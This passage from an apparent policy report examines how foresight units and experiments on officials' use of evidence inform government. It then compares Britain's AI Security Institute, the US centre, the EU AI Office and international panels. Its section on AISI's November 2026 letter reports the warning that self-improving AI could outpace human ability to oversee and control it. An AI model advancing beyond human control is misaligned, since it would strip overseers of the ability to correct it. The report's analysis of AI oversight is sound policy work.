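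One letter, on technology for social care, shows how contact with officials and uptake of advice can go together without one causing the other. The government enacted three of the letter's four recommendations. An interviewee said that the policy team had helped to come up with those three, "if not written for themselves". Working with the team may have made the advice more practical, or the officials may have used the letter to lend prestige to what they already wanted to do.

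It is also hard to tell whether having a named customer makes policy use more likely. Some departments refused to take part in Foresight projects relevant to them, according to Dunleavy and colleagues, so those that joined were probably more interested from the start. GO-Science now looks for a clear customer when it chooses projects, so later evaluators may have no projects without a customer for comparison.

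The argument that good timing helps a report influence policy rests mainly on two successes, the flooding and obesity reports, which both appeared shortly before major government strategies. The obesity strategy followed its report by only three months, so officials must have been working on it already. The report could have influenced the strategy's content, but is unlikely to have prompted it.

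A senior sponsor is clearly not enough to get findings used. All the council's letters went to the prime minister, yet some of their recommendations led to no action. Interviewees said the letters did not come up in conversation after publication. The government's chief scientific adviser also backed every Foresight project, but Penning-Rowsell and colleagues think the flooding project did better because it was his top priority and he helped the team get access across government. Their explanation depends on how hard a sponsor works, which is difficult to measure afterwards.

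The evaluations also differ on recommendations. Ryan's interviewees wanted specific ones, whereas the flooding team deliberately made none because Defra regarded policy as its own job. Each approach may suit its circumstances, since a department already writing a strategy may mostly need to know how large a problem is, while an official who receives an unexpected letter needs to know what to do with it.

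Repeated contact after publication could plausibly increase uptake, but it clearly costs money. Nearly four-fifths of respondents to Dunleavy and colleagues' survey agreed that Foresight could do more to sustain a project's impact after it finished. The evaluators recommended spending 30% to 40% of a project's budget on follow-up. In the illustrative budget for a five-person unit, publishing and briefing received 1.2%, not counting analysts' time. Nobody has tested whether spending the larger share would increase uptake. A unit could test this by randomly choosing which of several similar findings receive extra follow-up. Randomised studies of officials have so far tested much narrower questions.

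### Influence without citations

Many practitioners would object that these evaluations measure the wrong thing. In their view, foresight works mainly by changing how officials think, and officials may never connect a later decision with a workshop they attended years before. Penning-Rowsell and colleagues cite the policy researcher Carol Weiss, who argued in 1980 that research seldom supplies an answer that policymakers apply directly, and instead provides ideas that gradually "creep into policy deliberations".

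The Foresight projects offer some evidence that foresight work can influence policy without being credited. An official involved in the disease-testing device told Dunleavy and colleagues that the idea would not have come up without spending time with specialists in animal and human health. Another interviewee thought it was probably good that Defra believed it was coming up with the flooding ideas itself. If the most successful influence goes uncredited in this way, citation counts will underestimate it.

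A finance ministry has to compare a foresight unit with other uses of the money, and it can't do so if no result would ever count against the unit. Even a unit that changed nothing can claim to have changed minds. This is a good reason to try to measure the benefit, but a weaker reason to rely on citations alone. An evaluator can also ask officials to write down their assumptions and plans before an exercise and again a year later, which can reveal effects that began in conversation. Ryan suggests that advisers decide in advance which short-, medium- and long-term outcomes they hope for, so that nobody can pick out the successes afterwards.

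Evidence of influence may not be enough to secure funding. Officials praised *Future Flooding* more than any other Foresight project that Dunleavy and colleagues examined, but one senior official said, "We would have been less enthusiastic if we'd been paying the bill." The project cost about £1 million over 18 months, roughly three times as much as a typical value-for-money study by the National Audit Office.

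## Experiments on how officials respond to evidence

Researchers can estimate what officials would have done without a finding by choosing at random which officials receive it. This is rarely possible when evaluating a decision afterwards. Most such experiments involve local government and social programmes, because researchers need hundreds of comparable officials and a policy measure that they already know works.

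### Demand for findings

The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from two experiments in Brazil, which Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran at conferences of a national association of municipalities and reported in *How Research Affects Policy*.

In one experiment, researchers offered 764 officials, about half of them mayors, the result of a study of programmes for young children. The officials could pay with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they offered the equivalent of about US$36. Those who saw a result moved about a third of the way from their earlier estimate to the study's. However, they gave too little weight to the study's size. A Colombian study had almost 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, so on simple statistical assumptions it deserved almost 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but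 officials gave it only 1.8 times as much.

The other experiment measured whether mayors acted on evidence. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes, which earlier trials had shown to work. About 38% of those invited attended. When the researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the uninvited group were using reminders. Attending the session had raised use by about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 21). Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation raised use by only about 4 points.

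This result suggests that officials sometimes fail to act simply because they lack information. But Hjort and colleagues chose a cheap, easy and uncontroversial policy, and they acknowledge that a recommendation without research behind it might have worked as well.

Training can also increase officials' demand for evidence. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) randomly assigned 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and Britain to a two-hour course on either citizens' assemblies or the use of evidence. The evidence course improved their statistical literacy and raised the amount they would pay for evidence, though political constraints still affected how they used it.

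### Fit with existing routines

A city may stop sending a letter even after finding in its own trial that the letter works. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to government messages. One trial compared the usual notice about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler one. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested change in only 27% of cases.

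| Comparison | Adoption in the first group | Adoption in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent the message, or created it for the trial | 67% | 12% |
| City's contact for the trial still worked there, or had left | 33% | 19% |
| Effect among the largest third, or the smallest | 38% | 17% |
| City had a larger population, or a smaller one | 32% | 22% |
| Result positive and statistically significant, or negative | 30% | 25% |

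The 55-point gap between existing and new messages is far too large to be due to chance, but the other differences could be. DellaVigna and colleagues asked researchers and nudge specialists to predict the gap, and these forecasters expected 11 points.

The most likely explanation is organisational inertia. If a city already sent a letter, it only had to change the wording, but a new letter needed staff and a schedule once the trial ended. The gap was similar for online messages, so printing costs don't explain it. It also appeared between trials in the same city, so the general competence of a city's government doesn't explain it either. But the researchers did not randomise which trials used existing messages, so some unmeasured difference could still be responsible.

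DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes. Having decision-makers prioritise the changes was a leading answer, ahead of funding, staff and training. The employees rated stronger evidence and simple reminders least helpful. This is discouraging for a foresight unit, because research and reminders are what it can most easily supply.

### What officials notice in a result

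In a conjoint experiment, researchers ask officials to choose between invented programmes whose features vary at random. This shows which features influence their choices, although choices on a survey have no real consequences. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,713 US local officials. They were under 1% of the people emailed, and were probably more interested in research than most.

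Officials were 28 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable politics added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable politics, and fitting existing processes added 5.4. Evidence from a randomised experiment added only 2.2 points over evidence from a focus group, a difference that could easily be chance. Officials also judged evidence of large effects to be more credible, even when the method was no better. A dramatic result from an AI test might therefore lead officials to overlook how artificial the test was.

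The wording of results also affected officials' recommendations. In the housing version of Spohn and colleagues' experiment, a large effect meant that evictions fell from 6% to 4.5%. A researcher can accurately call that a fall of 25%, 1.5 percentage points or half a standard deviation (a measure of how much cities differ). Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when they read the percentage change than when they read either of the others. AI testers have a similar choice. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow nearly sixfold in a year. A briefing could report it that way or as a rise from 16 minutes to about an hour and a half. Giving both figures would make the briefing less likely to mislead.

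A short explanation may correct some of these errors. In Nakajima's 2021 experiments with 2,079 employees of US state and local education agencies, research findings had a large and lasting effect on beliefs only when officials also read a brief, accessible account of how researchers had produced the evidence.

### Good and bad news

Vivalt and Coville tested whether people resist disappointing results in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023). They recruited 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated the effect of a programme on school enrolment, then saw hypothetical results either better or worse than their estimate.

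On a scale where 0 means ignoring a result and 1 means adopting it completely, participants gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news. When Vivalt and Coville excluded answers outside that scale, the difference shrank to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Participants also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. In a simulation, someone with both biases would, after reading six studies, think a programme about 9% more effective than an unbiased reader would, and would be too confident in that estimate.

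By contrast, Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news among Brazilian officials. In *Does Evidence Affect Policy Making?*, a conjoint experiment with Japanese local officials, Igei, Umetani and colleagues (2026) found that evidence of no effect influenced choices more than evidence of a benefit. In another Japanese project, *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025) found in a trial with 808 people that rewarding walkers with donations to charity did not make them walk more. A separate group of 2,400 local officials and private-sector employees greatly overestimated the effect, which suggests that evidence of no effect may have to overcome considerable optimism.

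Officials may also accept bad news and then avoid hearing more of it. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* describes policymakers who learned that a widely used programme did not work. They lowered their opinion of it but also wanted fewer experiments. If ministers reacted to AI warnings this way, they could believe a unit's warnings and still cut its funding for testing.

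Officials may respond differently to evidence about AI capabilities than to evidence about government programmes. Evidence that a programme failed embarrasses the government that runs it, whereas evidence that an AI model can break into networks mostly concerns the company that built it. A security ministry could welcome such a finding because it helps justify the ministry's budget, while a ministry promoting AI adoption might resent it.

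### Probabilities and forecasts

Studies of how national security officials judge uncertainty are more relevant to AI warnings. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that 1,894 such officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, meaning they were surer of their judgements than their accuracy justified. They were especially prone to false positives, or believing things that turned out to be untrue. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

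This study tested officials' own judgements, so it does not establish how they treat other people's warnings, but it suggests that a unit should worry about overreaction as well as indifference. Its large sample of officials is also unusual. Friedman points out that researchers often study students or the general public instead, and that it is hard to know how far those findings apply to officials.

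Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the common worry that numbers make a forecast look more certain than it is. National security professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. But when they had to produce the numbers themselves, they became more overconfident, particularly the weakest forecasters. A foresight unit should therefore provide numerical probabilities itself, rather than write "likely" and leave a minister's office to turn that into a number.

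Stating probabilities as numbers also reduces misunderstanding. Intelligence agencies often assign an official numerical range to each probability phrase, but readers may not know it. In an experiment with 1,202 participants, Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) found that readers' interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when they saw numbers, alone or beside the phrase, than when they saw only the phrase. Britain's cyber agency could therefore print the range beside "highly likely" in the same sentence.

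Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than numbers did, but conveyed the probability itself less clearly. When an event forecast as unlikely occurred, forecasters kept more credibility if they had used numbers, but when it did not occur, words served them better. For events forecast as likely, the format made no difference to credibility. A unit can give the probability as a number and state its recommendation separately, so that it does not have to rely on implication.

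### From proven measures to AI warnings

In most of these experiments, officials learned how well a particular measure works. A monitoring unit more often reports that a problem is growing, and the remedy may be expensive, unproven or outside the reader's powers. The Brazilian mayors could adopt reminder letters without opposing a powerful industry or giving up the benefits of a new technology.

The finding about routines probably carries over best to AI, because inertia does not depend on the policy area. For example, firms could act on the British ministers' letter of April 2026 without waiting for a new scheme, because it recommended familiar security steps. But inertia also favours familiar measures when a new capability calls for an unfamiliar one, such as delaying a model's release.

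Vivalt and Coville asked some participants to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. When the results for cash transfers had wide confidence intervals, participants gave that programme 8.4 points less of the money and research 5.7 points more. This is sensible if waiting does little harm. But at AISI's February rate, models would be able to handle cyber tasks about 2.4 times as long by the end of a six-month study. A warning should therefore include the harm that waiting for better evidence could do.

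None of these experiments tested how officials interpret a doubling time, which AI testers often use to report a trend. None followed officials through a long series of warnings, some of which proved wrong. Both gaps matter for a unit that reports every few months, because its readers will judge each alert partly by the previous ones.

### Delivering a warning

The evidence on format is good enough to use now. A warning should put a number beside any probability phrase and briefly explain how the testers got their result. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of precision when they saw sample sizes than when they saw equivalent confidence intervals. AISI's statement that a model completed an attack in "3 of 10 attempts" already gives the sample size. But the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Since the Brazilian officials underreacted to sample size,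 the report should also say that 10 attempts are few.

Officials also seem to respond more to evidence when it comes with a specific action. *Improving Officials' Use of Evidence in the Design and Implementation* (2026) describes an experiment with Colombian municipal officials on programmes to prevent violence against women. Information raised the officials' estimates of effectiveness by 3.7 percentage points and their willingness to implement a programme by 0.15 points on a four-point scale. Both effects were larger when the evidence was strong and when the information included concrete guidance on implementation. These are modest changes in stated intentions, and AI warnings will often lack a remedy backed by strong evidence. But a unit can usually name the official with the power to act and an existing process they could use to respond. If a unit's rules forbid it to comment on policy,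 a policy team would need to add these details.

The experiments provide almost no evidence about timing. The Brazilian mayors attended their session a few weeks before their terms began, and the Colombian officials received their information during a national planning cycle. Both seem like good moments, but neither team tested a worse one. The best messenger is also uncertain. *BRIDGE Trial* (Arinaitwe Makaaru, 2026) registers a test of different messengers and ways of framing evidence with senior Ugandan officials. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a planned test of whether an AI platform helps officials in Sri Lanka use research.

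Different ways of delivering a warning would be difficult to test on ministers because there are too few of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32% to 42% in the share of people who act, a researcher would need about 360 people in each of two groups. But governments also send AI warnings to companies, and there are enough companies for a test of this size. A cyber agency could send half of the companies a general warning and the other half one that names a single step, then count how many in each group sign up for its free alert service. It could send the more successful version to all of them a few weeks later.

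## The record of government bodies that monitor frontier AI

On Sunday 29 November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the risk that AI could advance beyond human control. He quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The case is well documented, but no experiment has tested how a head of government responds to a warning about AI. AISI had spent three years building the staff and access to models that made its warning credible. The equivalent American centre does similar work with much less money, and in 2026 it lost two directors and held back some of its findings.

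### AISI's money and staff

The UK government committed £100 million in 2023 to a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 researchers, and it has since described itself as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research.

Two comparisons with the US centre imply that AISI's annual budget is roughly US$80 million to US$90 million, or £60 million to £68 million at US$1.33 to the pound. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the US centre's allocation at US$10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, includes a temporary loan in its figure of about US$15 million for the US centre, and reports that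 AISI has almost six times as much. AISI also has more than three times as many staff, so its budget per person is up to twice as large.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over two years, the money would roughly double AISI's annual budget, and over four it would add about half.

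The same package gave £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so they could contribute more than the Treasury. Credits on this scale would be awkward for AISI because they would make it dependent on the companies whose models it tests.

AISI competes with leading AI companies for staff. It has advertised research jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000, using a "technical talent allowance" to top up ordinary civil service salaries. At the top of the scale, the allowance makes up more than half of total pay. This lets AISI hire specialists without waiting for the government to reform civil service pay, though the companies can still pay far more. But a government could damage AISI's recruitment without cutting any posts, by withholding the allowance from new staff.

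### From internal results to a public series

AISI began testing models in November 2023 but did not publish an analysis of trends across them until its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Until then, it shared its results mainly within government and with the companies.

AISI published some of its test results, but only insiders had the full series. In May 2024 it released headline results from tests of publicly available models, covering cyberattack, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the strength of the models' safeguards. Late that year AISI and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

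Keeping the series private probably made companies more comfortable cooperating, and it kept useful details from attackers. But it also meant that an MP or journalist could not have noticed if AISI had quietly reduced its testing.

AISI had also made its testing software, Inspect, freely available by May 2024. If the institute lost its funding, other testers could keep using Inspect, but they would not have AISI's unpublished tests or its agreements with companies.

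### Access to models

The joint evaluations of 2024 and the test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 took place before release because the developers agreed to them; AISI has no legal power to require such tests. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Missing the newest model can matter a great deal for a trend line, because that model would reveal a change in the trend.

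Another government's export controls might also prevent a company from giving a foreign tester access to its models, even if the company is willing. Transformer reports that the US administration imposed such controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026.

Sunak defended AISI in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), arguing that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework". Voluntary testing only partly prevents this, because companies still choose which models to hand over. Burnham left that choice to them in November, when he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

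### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the same month. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department and most digital policy to the culture department. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office takes over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services and AISI, and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet includes a new AI Taskforce. AISI therefore moved intact to a department nearer the prime minister.

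Dunlop criticises the reorganisation in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government. She argues that the old department had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up, and warns that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The AI minister now answers to two departments, and neither runs the Government Digital Service, which builds online services.

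Dunlop's argument is strongest on the use of AI in public services, because the digital service had struggled to change other departments even when it was in the Cabinet Office. It applies less to AISI, whose urgent findings need to reach the prime minister and security ministers. The extra money in October and Burnham's use of the letter in November are consistent with a successful move, but AI had become so prominent that Burnham might have listened to AISI wherever it was based.

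AISI's link with the prime minister had depended heavily on one person. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, which Transformer cited in July as a sign of AISI's influence. At the end of September she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and took advisory posts as vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office announced the change in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) and promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". The November letter suggests that AISI could reach Burnham without its chief technology officer also being his adviser.

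Parliament had more trouble getting a meeting with AISI. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for one in July, for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair complains that AISI did not respond until September and then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026). The reorganisation may have caused some of the delay. Still, a unit that relies entirely on the prime minister's interest is vulnerable if the next prime minister cares less, and MPs who know its work could help defend it.

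### The letter of 29 November 2026

In the week before the letter, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and the Bank of England warned about risks from frontier AI. On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do.

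The letter carries Sunday's date and runs to four pages. It came from AISI's two directors, as the institute's web page for de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, records. (Four months after the reorganisation, the foot of that page still placed AISI in the abolished department.)

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes its main points. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability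 to oversee and control them, but said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

On Monday 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees. At 15:14 his office posted its account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which stated that he had asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. The letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) went online ten minutes later. Burnham read its main conclusion to the committee. He called for a G20 agreement on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. He also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. That evening he followed up with a two-page letter to the MPs, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

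Burnham relayed the warning more accurately than two ministers had relayed AISI's findings in April, when they turned a doubling time for cyber tasks into one for AI in general. He kept the words "highly uncertain" when he quoted the conclusion. Headlines such as *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) were less likely to include them. But because the letter was public, anyone could immediately compare what he told the committee with what AISI had written, which had not been possible in April.

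### How much the letter changed

Burnham's quotation is clear uptake, but it is much harder to tell which of the day's announcements depended on the letter.

| What Burnham announced or did | Likely role of the letter | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Warned MPs that AI could outpace human control | Large, since he quoted its conclusion | Conversations with AISI and company heads |
| Created an AI Cabinet Committee | Uncertain, since the letter was a day old | He had already moved AI strategy to the centre of government in July |
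| Called for a G20 agreement | It supplied part of the argument | Britain was already due to hold the G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Promised details of new international standards from AISI | Uncertain | The October funding already covered technical standards |
| Ordered reviews of the government's cyber defences | Probably small | The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions |

The dates suggest that the letter did not play a large role in most of these decisions. Burnham had talked to Amodei and Hassabis the day before the letter was dated, and ministers rarely design a cabinet committee in a day. He told the MPs that AI had assisted the attack on the pensions department, and that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. Because of those attacks, he would have had to address AI on Monday even without AISI's letter.

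AISI may have had more influence than its letter did. The Prime Minister's Office reported that Burnham had been talking to both the institute and company heads "over recent days", so the letter may have repeated what he had already heard. In that case, an evaluator looking only for changes after 29 November would miss most of AISI's effect.

Knowing who asked for the letter would also help. If AISI volunteered it, the letter tests whether a monitoring body can get an unwelcome finding to the top of government. If Downing Street requested it for the hearing, it looks more like the Council for Science and Technology's letter on social care, where officials helped shape the advice they later accepted. An evaluator would need the request for the letter, if there was one, and drafts of Burnham's remarks from before the weekend. The first papers proposing the Cabinet committee would be just as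 useful, because their date could rule out the letter as a cause.

At a minimum, the letter gave Burnham an official source, independent of the companies, for a claim that would have sounded alarmist from a politician alone. Without it, he would have had to rely on the word of Amodei and Hassabis, who both run companies with a large stake in how governments respond.

### The American centre

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

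Its leadership has also changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. ABC News reports that Fall resigned, but Khanna (2026), a congressman's letter to the Commerce Department, cites public reporting that the White House ousted him. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

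Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about this on 26 June (Budd, 2026). His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presents publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. Khanna, a Democrat, asked for an explanation in August, so the centre had at least some defenders in both parties.

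The ban was not complete. NIST lists the centre's assessments of two publicly downloadable Chinese models released in June and August 2026. It has also issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do.

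ABC News's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. But these newer entries name only Chinese models. Publishing assessments of foreign models while withholding those of American ones would mislead readers about where the risks are. The centre may be withholding more than its assessments of American models, since Khanna also accused it of refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

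The people the centre answers to have changed more than its formal place in government. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes an October plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

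Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. So far the evidence supports the critics' concern about publication, and there is little sign that the centre has gained influence. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the government took the model offline, but the evaluation apparently had little effect on that decision, which came out of a contest between presidential advisers and cabinet members. Kratsios and Cairncross were already co-managing the centre by then.

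Developers' own documents also suggest that AISI has contributed more technically than the US centre. OpenAI's published safety information for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the US centre found, although the centre may have reported some privately. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, so a lack of money or authority is a more likely explanation for the difference than a lack of skill.

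A lack of money does not explain the ban on publishing, however. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from US$11 million to US$28 million in the 2027 financial year. The administration wanted this increase while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from US$843.9 million to US$729.2 million. It made the request in the same month that it stopped the centre publishing its assessments, so the centre's funding was a misleading measure of its health.

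### The EU AI Office and the Article 90 alert

The European Commission's AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. Unlike the British and American bodies, it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. The Commission has said the office has more than 125 staff, but only some of them monitor frontier models. Others promote AI research, support industry's use of AI or handle other parts of the Act, so the figure can't be compared directly with AISI's headcount.

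| Body | Money | Staff | Place in government | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, UK | About US$80 million to US$90 million a year, before the extra £120 million | More than three times the US centre's | Cabinet Office | None; companies volunteer access |
| US centre (formerly CAISI) | US$10 million a year, or about US$15 million with a loan | Less than a third of AISI's | NIST, with White House officials as co-managers | None; companies volunteer access |
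| AI Office, EU | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125, including many who do not monitor models | European Commission | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can impose fines |

The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of any AI developer. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for classification as a systemic risk. That classification brings extra duties for the developer. One of the conditions is high-impact capability, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

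The alert must state the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the developer. The AI Office informs the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, test the model itself or have independent experts test it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

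This is stronger than AISI's letter in one respect, because the alert can lead directly to the use of legal powers over a company. But under Article 90 the Commission "may" use those powers. It is not required to open an investigation, or to tell the panel what it has decided by a set deadline, and a duty to respond would need both requirements.

It is unclear whether the panel has ever sent an alert. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish one, so the lack of a public alert could mean that the panel has found nothing serious enough, that it is reluctant to use the power, or that the Commission is handling an alert in confidence. The simplest remedy would be for the Commission to publish the number of alerts each year, withholding details if necessary, so that the public could at least tell whether the panel was not sending alerts or the Commission was ignoring them.

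### Two international panels

The International AI Safety Report reviews the published science on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Britain launched the project after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023, and AISI announced the first version in May 2024, with 30 countries taking part.

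The British government pays for the report's secretariat, which AISI hosts. Other countries therefore get a shared assessment largely at Britain's expense, though experts also contribute a great deal of time. A cut to AISI could damage a report that 30 countries use, and the others would have no say in the decision. Governments that value the report could reduce this risk at little cost by sharing the secretariat's funding, or by agreeing in advance which country would take it over.

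The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Each year the panel gives a summary of the evidence to the Global Dialogue, a UN meeting on AI governance. The panel relies on the UN Secretariat for support, and the Secretariat has to divide the money it gets from member states among many other tasks.

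| Panel | Who supports it | Who receives its work | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | British government, through AISI | Participating governments and the public | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN Secretariat | UN member states, at the Global Dialogue | None |

The Safety Report avoids recommending policies, and the General Assembly asked the UN panel for summaries that are relevant to policy without prescribing it. This makes agreement easier among countries that disagree about regulation, but it also leaves each government free to welcome a report without acting on it. The UN panel has a modest advantage because it has a fixed date and an audience every year, while governments can read the Safety Report whenever they like.

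The panels work too slowly to replace AISI or the US centre, because reviewers need published research and a model can be months old before researchers have studied it properly. They are more useful for establishing what is already known, so that a minister who receives an alarming test result can check whether it fits the wider evidence. They would struggle to do even this if national testers stopped publishing, because reviewers would no longer have access to the results.

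### Scenarios beside measurements

GO-Science published its five updated AI scenarios in the same year that AISI issued its warnings. The scenarios cover questions that AISI's tests leave out. A department could not work out from a time horizon for hacking tasks alone whether it was in "Slow Burn" or "Open Frontier", the two scenarios with the same low capability score. It would also need to know who has the models and how well organisations defend themselves.

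Measurements can help officials decide which scenarios deserve more attention. AISI's letter suggests that it has become harder to rely on progress slowing, though AISI was too uncertain to rule out a slowdown. A department that had tested its plans only against slow progress would have good reason to test them against faster progress too.

The scenarios could also make AISI's warnings more useful. The health or transport department cannot tell from a letter about self-improving AI what to prepare for. Scenario writers can work through the consequences for hospitals, ports or benefit payments, and departments can discuss them before a new test result arrives.

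The July reorganisation may have made this cooperation harder. GO-Science and AISI were both in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, but the fact sheet does not mention GO-Science. If GO-Science followed science policy into the business department, the people who measure AI and those who write scenarios about it now work under different ministers. The new AI Cabinet Committee could bring their work together, for example by asking GO-Science to review its scenarios whenever AISI reports a large change in a trend.

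### No test of deep cuts

Most of these bodies are young and have grown. AISI expanded from a taskforce to an institute with a budget of perhaps £60 million a year, which is due to rise. The EU and the UN set up entirely new bodies. None of these bodies is publicly known to have fallen to a minimum budget, so their record offers no evidence of what happens to a monitoring unit's findings when it does.

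Growth also makes their influence hard to explain, because worry about AI could account for both AISI's budget and the attention it receives. British ministers from both main parties have supported the institute while AI was becoming more powerful and prominent almost every month. A better test of its influence would come if public interest in AI faded, or if AISI reported something that a government badly wanted not to hear.

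The US centre shows roughly how a monitoring unit works with about a sixth of AISI's funding. It still tests models, employs respected specialists and issues guidance. Its weakness is due partly to its size and partly to the White House, which removed its leaders and stopped some of its reports. A cut of five-sixths at AISI might do more harm than the comparison suggests, because AISI would have to break up teams and abandon long series of tests that the US centre never had. But it might do less harm if ministers kept listening to AISI.

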